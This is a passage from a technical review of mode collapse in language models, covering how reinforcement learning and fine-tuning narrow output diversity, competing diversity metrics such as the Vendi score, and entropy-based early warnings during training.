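These curves also show a limit of the Good–Turing estimate. In Python at the two harder levels, the last 256 samples added at most 0.07 modes per question, or less than one new mode per 3,000 samples. The estimate would put coverage close to 100%, although the model had missed hundreds of valid answers. It measures how much of what the model can produce has already appeared, so a completely collapsed model gets full coverage. Detecting missing answers requires knowing the acceptable answers from another source, just as recognising premature convergence requires knowing of a better optimum.

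Part of the concentration comes from the prompt, because the MathIR questions contain some guidance on the order of operations. Removing this guidance raised the number of distinct solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by about 0.87 at the second and third levels. Different models also tend to settle on different answers. For all 21 pairs of frontier models, four samples from each contained more distinct solutions than the average of eight samples from either one.

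### How an early lead can grow

d'Aliberti and colleagues, building on earlier work, attribute the concentration to the feedback in RLVR by which an already common correct answer earns more rewards and crowds out equally correct ones. Even a slight lead at the start can be enough.

They show this in a simplified model in which each mode has its own adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities as they do for tokens. The average training step raises the score of a correct mode with probability π in proportion to

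π(1 − P),

where P is the total probability of a correct answer. If two correct modes have probabilities of 30% and 20% and everything else is wrong, their scores rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The first mode pulls ahead although both earn the same reward. In the long run, it takes over completely.

When an evolutionary algorithm chooses parents in proportion to fitness, two equally fit types keep the same ratio on average, and only drift changes it. The ratio between equally successful strategies also stays the same in Liu's model of RLVR. In the model used by d'Aliberti and colleagues, however, the ratio widens systematically, so a language model could lose equally good alternatives faster than drift would remove them from a large population.

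A mode also becomes harder to recover as it gets rarer, because it appears less often and so has fewer chances to be rewarded. A mode with a probability of 0.1% per sample appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 samples.

The simplified model leaves out the weights that all outputs share, along with several details of real training, so it shows that the feedback is possible but not how strong it is. The researchers' remedy provides some experimental support for the feedback. It stores one example of each correct mode discovered during training and keeps training on all of them equally, however rarely those modes now appear. In the smallest model, this replay raised the final PCMD from 0.004 to 0.37, averaged over the five domains, and pass@8 from 44% to 80%.

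But storing only the first correct mode for each question produced 58% of the gain in PCMD. Much of the benefit therefore came from replaying a past success rather than from balancing several modes. Replay also cannot preserve a mode the model never found.

### Why extra sampling recovers so little

If a valid answer has a probability of 0.01%, it takes 10,000 samples on average to see it once. If 5% of outputs are invalid, those samples will include about 500 invalid ones. An automatic checker can discard them, but for stories or research ideas, someone has to read all the samples or trust another model's judgement.

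Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 language models. They describe it as a failure of calibration. They use that term for how a model divides probability between valid and invalid outputs, not for how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. To measure diversity, they use entropy to calculate the effective number of valid answers, then divide it by the number of valid answers that exist.

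A model can fail by ranking invalid tokens above valid ones. In one story-writing test, the researchers forced a Qwen model to continue the opening "In" with low-ranked tokens. The token ranked 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", while the one ranked 35,007th began a story in Darth Vader's castle that received full marks from the judge, another language model. Any cutoff that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must keep the first of these if it keeps the second. The judge agreed with human ratings about 81% of the time, so its labels are approximate.

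A model can rank the valid tokens first but divide the probability among them too unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens highest when asked to name a random US state. With the temperature adjusted and sampling limited to exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid choices, it named every state about equally often and made no errors. In practice, nobody knows that number at each step, and the standard methods for estimating it did worse.

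Raising the temperature without a cutoff can make invalid tokens more likely without making rare valid ones more likely. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90% and another 1%, while 900 invalid tokens have 0.01% each. At a temperature of 2, the common valid token falls to 9%, the rare one stays at 1%, and the invalid tokens rise from 9% to 90% in total, though each is still unlikely.

The losses multiply over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which token probabilities fall by a constant factor with each rank. As the required share of valid outputs approaches 100%, each point with more than one valid choice at least halves the highest achievable diversity. After ten such points, the model can cover less than a thousandth of the valid answers, as measured by the effective number. Real token probabilities don't follow this pattern exactly,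 so the figure only illustrates how the losses build up.

The ModeBench experiments are broadly consistent with this. In the smallest model after Dr. GRPO training, no temperature up to 2 raised PCMD above about 0.02 in the four domains where it was measurable. For GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of distinct correct answers in eight samples from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21% and halved the number of distinct answers, as most outputs ran to the length limit.

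### Concentration and its cause

In an extreme case, one batch of just 16 samples can show that a model's answers are concentrated. If all 16 are the same, the true probability of that answer is at least 83%, at 95% confidence. A mixed batch gives a much less precise estimate. If 10 of the 16 samples agree, the probability of their answer could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, so a reliable comparison needs many questions or many more samples.

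A batch cannot show that fine-tuning caused the concentration, because the model may already have been narrow. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared short continuations from three families of open models with the continuations in their training text. The models' output was less varied in every case, even with ordinary sampling that excluded no tokens. The shortfall in the entropy-based effective number was 12% for OLMo and 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so preference tuning or RLVR cannot have caused their shortfall.

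ModeBench's results for frontier models have the same limitation, since d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of those models for comparison. Their evidence that RLVR narrows a model's answers comes from the Qwen experiments, in which they sampled answers to the same test questions at the same temperature before and after training. The replay experiments also compare runs with the same starting model, questions and number of new samples. These runs differed only in whether the model learned from its stored answers, so the gap in diversity between them must come from the training procedure.

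## How the verdict changes with the definition of diversity

Stories and summaries have no automatic checker like ModeBench's to sort them into modes, so researchers usually score how much the outputs differ from one another. Different scores measure different kinds of variety, so one can rise while another falls on the same outputs.

### Words, meanings and contradictions

Lexical diversity scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total. "The child was happy" and "A kid felt joyful" contain six two-word runs, all different, so they get the maximum score of 1 although they mean almost the same thing. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" make opposite claims, but only four of their six runs are distinct, so they score 0.67.

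Long texts reuse more of their words, which lowers this ratio. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divided the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number to expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V tokens, where T is the total number of n-grams:

U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ])

They averaged this over runs of one to five tokens.

Semantic diversity scores usually start from an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common score is the mean distance, which is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. The two sentences about the child should be close, but the two about the drug may be close as well, because they share a topic and most of their words.

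An inference model can tell the drug sentences apart. This classifier estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of a pair is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. The contradiction score is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs, so it is 0 when all outputs imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they all contradict one another. If the classifier gives the drug sentences a 95% chance of contradiction and a 1% chance of implication, they score 1.94.

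Inference models are normally trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared longer outputs sentence by sentence, matching sentences by position. With this method, one extra sentence at the start of a story misaligns all the sentences after it.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number. For K outputs, it arranges all the pairwise similarities in a K × K matrix, divides by K and finds the eigenvalues λ, which measure how much the outputs vary along each of K independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the answer shares in the entropy formula:

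Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two outputs with similarity s, the matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, because multiplying by the matrix scales the vector (1, 1) by the first value and (1, −1) by the second.

| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
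| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are each class's share of the samples. The batch of 16 with 10, 3, 2 and 1 samples per answer then scores 2.8, the same as its entropy-based effective number.

The Vendi score can distinguish batches that have the same mean distance. Suppose 16 outputs form two groups of eight identical texts, with a similarity of 0 between the groups. The mean distance is 64/120, or 0.53. Sixteen different outputs with a similarity of 0.47 between every pair have the same mean distance, but their Vendi score is 7.7, compared with 2.0 for the two groups.

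A Vendi score near 2 can also come from many small differences within a single kind of answer. For example, sixteen paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 to one another score 1.76.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of 21 embedding-based measures rose when the data contained more groups, more evenly filled groups or groups that were further apart. Several measures beat the mean distance on all of these tests, and graph entropy did best overall. Each test set had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for batches of 16. They also found that the same name can refer to different formulas. "Remote-Clique" is the sum of the distances in one paper and their mean in another, so anyone reporting a diversity score should give the formula.

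### Four scores for the same stories

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four scores to 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct versions, and six models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. For stories, the Think version gave these results:

| Checkpoint | Lexical | Mean distance | Contradiction | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 6.9 |
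| After SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 2.9 |
| After DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 2.6 |
| After RLVR | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 2.6 |

Over the whole of training, the lexical score more than tripled, the contradiction score barely changed, and the mean distance fell. Someone who monitored only n-grams would therefore have reported a large gain in diversity. The measures also moved in different directions within a single stage, as DPO lowered the mean distance but raised the lexical and contradiction scores.

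Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express similar content in varied words. That is plausible, but part of the lexical rise may come from less repetition within each story. The lexical score pools all 16 outputs, so repeated phrases lower it whether they occur within one story or across several. Base models often get stuck in loops. If that happened here, training could have raised the score by reducing this repetition, without changing how much the stories differed from one another. The fall in the Vendi score adds little evidence that the content is similar because, as the researchers point out, it uses the same embeddings as the mean distance.

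All four scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the verdict there is the same whichever score the researcher picks. Between the base and final Think models, the lexical score fell from 0.45 to 0.32, the mean distance from 0.17 to 0.05, the contradiction score from 1.08 to 0.70 and the Vendi score from 2.1 to 1.3.

The choice of tasks also affects the stage at which diversity falls. The next table shows the change in mean distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

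| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RLVR | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56, −6, −1 | −49, −9, −4 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | −37, −44, 0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64, −6, 0 | −39, +21, −37 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60, −8, +6 | −9, −63, −3 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | −65, −11, −1 |

For the Think version, SFT caused most of the diversity loss on every task. For the Instruct version, DPO removed far more diversity than SFT on CRUXEval, but on GSM8K it restored diversity that RLVR then removed. The average loss at each stage does not show these differences. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the one rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while an otherwise similar one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

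The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers also tested whether the reasoning makes the answers less diverse. They concluded that suppressing it did not restore any diversity. Most of their figures support this, but on one summarisation task the mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. The share of summaries that a judge model rated above the reference summary also fell on that task, from 38% to 13%, so much of the new variety may have come from bad summaries.

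### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean distance over all 16 outputs and again over only the correct ones, to distinguish a loss of correct alternatives from a loss of mistakes. If the mean distance falls as much among the correct outputs as among all of them, the model's correct answers have become less varied. If it hardly falls among the correct outputs, the lost variety consisted mostly of mistakes.

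The last column below divides the fall among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
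| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The summary by Karouzos and colleagues gives different shares, presumably because it includes other checkpoints, but the order of the tasks is the same: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most of the collapse on IFEval was therefore a loss of acceptable answers, while on HumanEval it was mostly a loss of wrong ones.

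The HumanEval result is shaky, though. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the final Instruct model solved about 161. A problem counts only if it has at least two correct answers, so the two averages cover very different sets of problems, and the base model's set probably contains the easiest ones.

Variety among correct solutions is useful for voting, which means taking the most common final answer from several samples. Two models each solved about 49% of algebra problems with one sample. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the model whose correct outputs were twice as diverse, and by 7 points for the other.

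### Edits that vary only on the surface

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between wording and purpose in automated research. In its experiments, an AI model repeatedly edits the code of another model's training or prompting system, runs the result and keeps the edit if a chosen score improves. The edits are both steps in a search and outputs of a model, so a narrowing of them can be both premature convergence and mode collapse. The model sees a summary of what it did before, so its edits aren't independent of each other, as repeated samples would be.

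The researchers measured surface diversity as the average difference in text among the 20 most recently accepted edits. To measure diversity of purpose, they embedded a one-sentence description of each edit and clustered the embeddings. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, surface diversity stayed roughly flat while the number of active clusters fell by 50–70%.

They also sorted the edits into nine categories, such as changes to the architecture, the data or the learning schedule. On a task of fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, the entropy over these categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between rounds 30 and 300, so the effective number of categories fell from 5.8 to 3.3. Surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout.

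For example, in one logged run, the model's early edits replaced a type of layer, lengthened the training sequences and added a technique to reduce overfitting. Later, the model raised the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 240, and 32 rounds after that it lowered the number to 220.

He et al. suggest that selection and memory reinforce each other. A category's share of the accepted edits depends on how often the model proposes it and how often it passes the test. If 60% of proposals are small adjustments and 40% are structural changes, and 30% of the adjustments pass but only 10% of the structural changes do, then adjustments make up about 82% of the accepted edits. The accepted edits enter the summary, which encourages the model to propose similar ones. This is a conceptual model, and He et al. did not measure each step.

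The narrowing seems to have been harmful, because more than small adjustments remained to be made. By round 300, the gains on the chosen score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. When the researchers favoured neglected categories and rejected proposals that resembled recent ones, the share of the gains that carried over rose from 44% to 71%, and the chosen score was almost as high. This is a good reason to prefer the purpose-based measures here, since they track a kind of variety that affects the result.

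The categories could have biased the finding. He and colleagues reduced that risk by deriving them from other systems' logs and fixing them before their own runs. They report that the narrowing also appeared with coarser, finer and human-made categories. With a second editing tool, surface diversity was higher, at 0.74, but the entropy over categories was still only 1.22.

### The embedding model and the size of the classes

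The result also depends on the tool used to measure meaning or structure. When Karouzos and colleagues scored the correct MBPP programs, diversity fell between the base and final Instruct models by 70% with a general sentence-embedding model, by 62% with an embedding model designed for code, and by 25% when they compared the programs' syntax trees. An alarm set at a 50% decline would go off with either embedding model but not with the syntax trees.

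Human judgements can help in choosing between tools, although the best choice may depend on the task. *PLDiv* (2026) used five embedding models to test how well four diversity metrics predicted people's ratings of sets of ten texts. The paper's proposed metric did consistently well on prompt completion and dialogue responses, but on story completion the metrics differed in how well they matched the ratings.

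*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that three embedding-based scores ranked ways of organising groups of AI agents in nearly the same order, while a count of distinct three-word sequences did not always match. Agreement among embedding-based scores is only weak support for a ranking, because the scores can share the same weaknesses. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a better check. The researchers used blind evaluations of 200 pairs of conversation excerpts from across the range of embedding distances, and also ran a topic model that does not use embeddings.

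If a researcher sorts outputs into classes, the size of the classes matters just as much. In *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an interview participant described stories with many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?" Sixteen such stories with 16 different plots have an effective number of 16 by plot and 1 by character name. Averaging the two entropies, (ln 16 + 0)/2 = ln 4, gives an effective number of 4.

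*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) averages entropies in this way over eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. The score therefore gives the name as much weight as the narrative structure. Equal weights could suit a test for repetitive habits, but a novelist looking for plot ideas would probably want different ones.

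### Output length

Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with similar output lengths had very different diversity. Answers to GSM8K averaged 137 words and had a mean distance of 0.13, while answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions averaged 142 words and had a mean distance of 0.26. But these figures are averages over all the models, so they don't show whether the base and final models wrote outputs of different lengths on the same task. Such a difference could distort the comparison.

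Embedding models can also ignore part of a long text. The model used to compute the mean distances between stories reads only the first 384 tokens by default, and the stories averaged about 700 words. Unless the researchers changed that setting, two stories with the same opening and different endings would have been measured as nearly identical.

### Temperature

The Olmo 3 comparison used a shared temperature of 0.6, but the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its lexical score by 18% on average, its mean distance by 11% and its contradiction score by 3%. The recommended setting also restricts sampling more tightly to the most likely tokens, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of temperature.

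The choice of setting has little effect on the main result. The final Think model's mean distance is 64% below the base model's at the shared setting and 68% below it at the recommended one. The effect can be much larger for a single task. On MBPP, the change of setting alone lowered the base model's mean distance by about a third, from 0.43 to 0.29.

Comparing models at the same temperature isolates the effect of training, but finding out what users will see requires running each model at the setting its users get.

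He and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 did little to broaden their research loop. Averaged over the four tasks, the entropy over categories at round 300 rose only from 1.18 to 1.24, and the share of gains that carried over hardly changed.

### Diversity compared with what

"Collapse" implies a comparison, and changing the reference point can reverse the verdict. Springer and colleagues compared stories from base and instruction-tuned models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger base models were more diverse, but larger tuned models were generally less diverse, so the gap grew with size. In their own training runs, stories also became less diverse as the number of supervised fine-tuning examples increased, so more training data looks harmful when the base model is the reference.

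Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reached the opposite verdict because they compared models with the people who supplied the fine-tuning data. In their experiments, training on more SFT examples brought the models closer to those people's level of diversity. The two findings are compatible because the effect of SFT depends on its examples. The change counts as a loss if the examples are less varied than the base model's outputs, and as a correction if they represent the population the model should imitate.

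The base model is a convenient reference because comparing against it isolates the effect of later training. But its outputs may be less diverse than its training data, as Wu and Farnia found. The size of that shortfall depends on the measure. For OLMo, it is 12% by the entropy-based effective number, 16% by an effective number based on pairs, and 21% by a count of distinct two-token sequences.

Human answers are often a more meaningful reference, but they can come from many people or from one. Sixteen people who each write one story will probably produce more variety than one person who writes sixteen. A model that simulates a survey should match the variety across many people, while a writing assistant might reasonably be compared with a single inventive author.

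Sometimes the task determines the required distribution. A model asked repeatedly to roll a fair die should give each of the six answers equally often, and no human data are needed to establish this.

### When more diversity is an error

Skobelev and colleagues use the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, where the model's answers are too varied.

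If 70% of a group answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, two people chosen at random from the group agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| Model's answers | Collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% yes, 5% no | 0.905 | 1.56 |
| 70% yes, 30% no | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 50% yes, 50% no | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 30% yes, 70% no | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The evenly split model has the highest diversity of the four but misrepresents the group. The ratio is limited because a model can match the group's diversity exactly while its answers favor the opposite opinion, as the last row shows.

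Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level, and the fourth was closest to 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Very small training sets, however, could move a model further from the human level. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio initially rose to 2.22.

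For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. The two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. The human programs had all passed the tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from wrong solutions.

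They also proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a model's probabilities fit the target's. Training that fits the target closely enough must therefore also match its diversity. But limited data can leave small errors that look like collapse. If the target is 50% yes and training runs produce 60% or 40% equally often, the runs average 50%, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

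### Whether any definition is neutral

Any two stories are alike in some ways and different in others, so a diversity score needs a rule for which differences count. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit with a framework in which lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity are the same kind of quantity, calculated over different structures. A lexical score counts n-grams, and a semantic score measures similarity to a set of reference embeddings. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one kind of diversity over another. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who had no shared definition of diversity in text and judged it mainly by reading many outputs.

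A stated purpose rules out most definitions of diversity, so not every verdict is arbitrary. Someone who needs several working algorithms has no reason to count differences in variable names, and someone simulating voters has no reason to want more variety than real voters show. When a program can check answers and sort them into modes, as in ModeBench, anyone can repeat the count and get the same result.

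A verifier still depends on its author's choice of what counts as different, such as whether the order of a sum matters. But the choice is public, so critics can change it and check whether the conclusion still holds. The code-research study's conclusion held when its categories changed. The claim that Olmo 3's stories lost diversity holds when mean distance is replaced with Vendi score, but not when it is replaced with n-grams, so the claim needs to specify that the stories lost variety in meaning.

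### A worked reporting specification

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to suggest plots to writers and wants to know whether training has caused mode collapse. It could decide on the following before looking at any results. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Offer a writer several different plots for one idea |
| What counts as different | The central conflict or its resolution; names, setting and wording do not count |
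| Valid outputs | Complete stories that follow the prompt, with the share of invalid ones reported separately |
| Main score | The chance that two valid stories for the same prompt have different plots, estimated from pairs of separate samples |
| Other scores | Lexical score, mean distance and Vendi score, with formulas and the name of the embedding model |
| Samples | 16 per prompt for 200 prompts, identical for every checkpoint; comparisons use only prompts with at least two valid stories at both checkpoints |
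| Decoding | The same temperature for all checkpoints, then a second run at the setting users get |
| Length | Median length at each checkpoint, and a repeat of all scores on stories within the same range of lengths |
| References | The base model, and 16 writers who each write one story for 50 of the prompts |
| Check on the labels | Two people judge 200 pairs without knowing which model wrote them |
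| Collapse | A score at least 0.10 below both references, with a 95% confidence interval for each difference that excludes zero |

If the main score is 0.85 for the base model, 0.80 for the writers and 0.55 for the fine-tuned model, the company should report a collapse. As effective numbers, these scores are equivalent to 6.7, 5 and 2.2 equally common plots. A fine-tuned score of 0.74 would be clearly lower than the base model's but only 0.06 below the writers', so it would not count as a collapse under this rule. If the lexical score had tripled, the company would report that too, but the verdict would stay the same because wording does not count as a difference in plot.

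## Whether the signals come before the loss of performance

A company that follows this specification will find out whether its model has collapsed, but only once training is over. An early warning has to arrive while someone can still stop the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint. A useful one would meet four conditions:

- It moves before performance falls, with enough time left to act.
- It predicts the outcome better than accuracy alone, which developers usually track anyway.
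- Someone has measured how often it misses failures and how often it gives false alarms.
- It works on runs that nobody used to choose its threshold.

False alarms matter because failures may be uncommon. If 10 runs in 100 fail, and an alarm goes off in nine of them but also in nine of the 90 healthy runs (10%), half of its 18 alarms are false.

Comparing lead times also takes care, since a run that learns more slowly can seem to collapse later for that reason alone. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) therefore compares runs at the same training score rather than at the same step.

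Lost diversity doesn't always lead to lost accuracy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which one system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while its output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The accuracy scores didn't reflect this change, but the example doesn't show that they would have fallen later.

### What policy entropy measures

Most proposed alarms for reinforcement learning use policy entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. The formula is the same as for answer shares. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training changes the probabilities to 97%, 2% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.15. Developers average this over many positions and prompts, which takes little extra computation because the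 model already computes the probabilities.

Policy entropy can be a poor measure of how diverse a model's answers are. Suppose a model writes 400-token solutions in which one token selects between two methods with equal probability, and each of the other 399 is fully determined by the tokens before it. Its average entropy is ln 2 / 400, or 0.0017 nats per token, which looks like total collapse even though the model uses both methods equally often. Another model might average 0.1 nats per token while only rewording one solution.

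*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines entropy over complete outputs, as the average of −log(probability of the output). This is a fairer measure for the two-method model, whose entropy is ln 2 however long the answer is, but it still counts every rewording as a different output.

### Fine-tuning depth and later training

Aphale and Liu tested whether a model's entropy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) predicts how well reinforcement learning will go. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved five checkpoints, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO in groups of eight. They did the same with four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and repeated everything with three random seeds.

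| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
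| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

On Qwen, the usual practice of starting from the most accurate checkpoint would have picked the one whose later peak performance was worst. On DeepSeek, entropy fell by more than half with no loss of performance.

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to a threshold accuracy of 0.083, below which most groups of eight give GRPO no signal. DeepSeek started at more than four times that accuracy. In one seed, the deepest Qwen checkpoint fell to 0.020 by step 200, but the threshold could not have identified it in advance because that checkpoint had started further above 0.083 than any other Qwen checkpoint.

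The size of the effect is also uncertain. The peaks come from 20 answers to each of 40 problems, and the gap in peak pass@10 between the shallowest and deepest Qwen checkpoints was 0.325. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 answers per problem after training, the gap was only 0.044 (0.597 against 0.553). The 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best, at 0.643, and all five checkpoints had scored higher before reinforcement learning than after it. The two evaluations are hard to reconcile, because the deepest checkpoint scored 0.553 in the second, above its supposed peak of 0.481 in the first.

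### Whether entropy adds anything to accuracy

Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10, while the correlation for pass@1 was −0.75. Pass@1 was therefore a slightly stronger predictor than entropy, with lower pass@1 tending to go with higher peak pass@10.

The number of SFT epochs, which is known without any measurement, predicted the peak better than entropy or accuracy did. On the averages in the table, the rank correlation with the peak is +0.7 for entropy, −0.9 for accuracy and −1 for epochs. Entropy, accuracy and the peak all changed with the amount of fine-tuning, so entropy may have predicted the peak only because it reflected that amount.

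Entropy could still improve predictions based on accuracy if the two carried different information, which depends on how strongly they correlate. Aphale and Liu do not report that correlation. After controlling for accuracy, entropy's correlation with the outcome would be about 0.05 if entropy and accuracy correlated at −0.9, and 0.45 if they correlated at −0.6. Fifteen runs are too few to reliably distinguish even 0.45 from zero.

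Neither relationship held for DeepSeek. Its highest-entropy checkpoint had the lowest peak, although the differences were about as small as the variation between seeds.

The best predictor in Aphale and Liu's study was entropy at step 10 of reinforcement learning, with a correlation of +0.82. This is their best evidence for an early signal, because they did not measure accuracy until step 50. For the same reason, they could not test whether accuracy at step 10 would have predicted as well.

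Later in training, it is unclear whether entropy or pass@10 fell first. In one seed of the deepest checkpoint, both fell between steps 50 and 200, entropy from 0.013 to 0.005 and pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.176.

### The two-stage alarm

Aphale and Liu built a two-stage warning from entropy. Stage 1 flags a checkpoint if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18. Stage 2 flags a run if its entropy drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 would save 62.5% of the training steps. The readings below come from one seed, and the peaks are averages over three seeds.

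| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Stage 1 | Drop by step 150 | Stage 2 | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | Pass | 24% | Pass | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | Flag | 44% | Pass | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | Flag | 56% | Flag | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | Pass | 28% | Pass | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | Flag | 64% | Flag | 0.481 |

The 3.8-epoch checkpoint had the second-healthiest reading at both stages but the second-worst peak. Aphale and Liu attribute its high entropy to this particular seed and cite it as a reason for adding Stage 2, but Stage 2 also misses the checkpoint. Its entropy averaged over the three seeds is 0.171, so Stage 1 would flag it. With those averages, however, Stage 1 flags four of the five checkpoints, including the 1.9-epoch one that Aphale and Liu recommend.

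If a peak below 0.7 counts as a failure, each stage catches two of the three failures in the table, and Stage 1 also gives one false alarm. These rates are weak evidence about other runs, because Aphale and Liu set the thresholds using the same Qwen runs.

DeepSeek is the only outside check, and since none of its runs failed, it can show false alarms but not missed failures. On average, all four checkpoints pass Stage 1, the deepest by only 0.005. The spread that Aphale and Liu report for that checkpoint implies that at least one of its three seeds fell below the 0.18 threshold and would have set off a false alarm.

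Stage 2 also comes late. The deepest Qwen checkpoint reached its best pass@10 at step 50, so by step 150 its pass@10 had been falling for up to 100 steps. An alarm at that point saves computing time but doesn't prevent the decline.

Some of these problems may come from the way Aphale and Liu measured entropy. Their probe runs the model on the prompt alone, so it measures only how uncertain the model is about the start of its answer. The reasoning in the training data's worked solutions had a median length of 518 tokens, and a model could settle on one opening phrase while still varying its method later, or the reverse. During training, the probe takes the lowest reading among five problems, so a single problem can determine the result.

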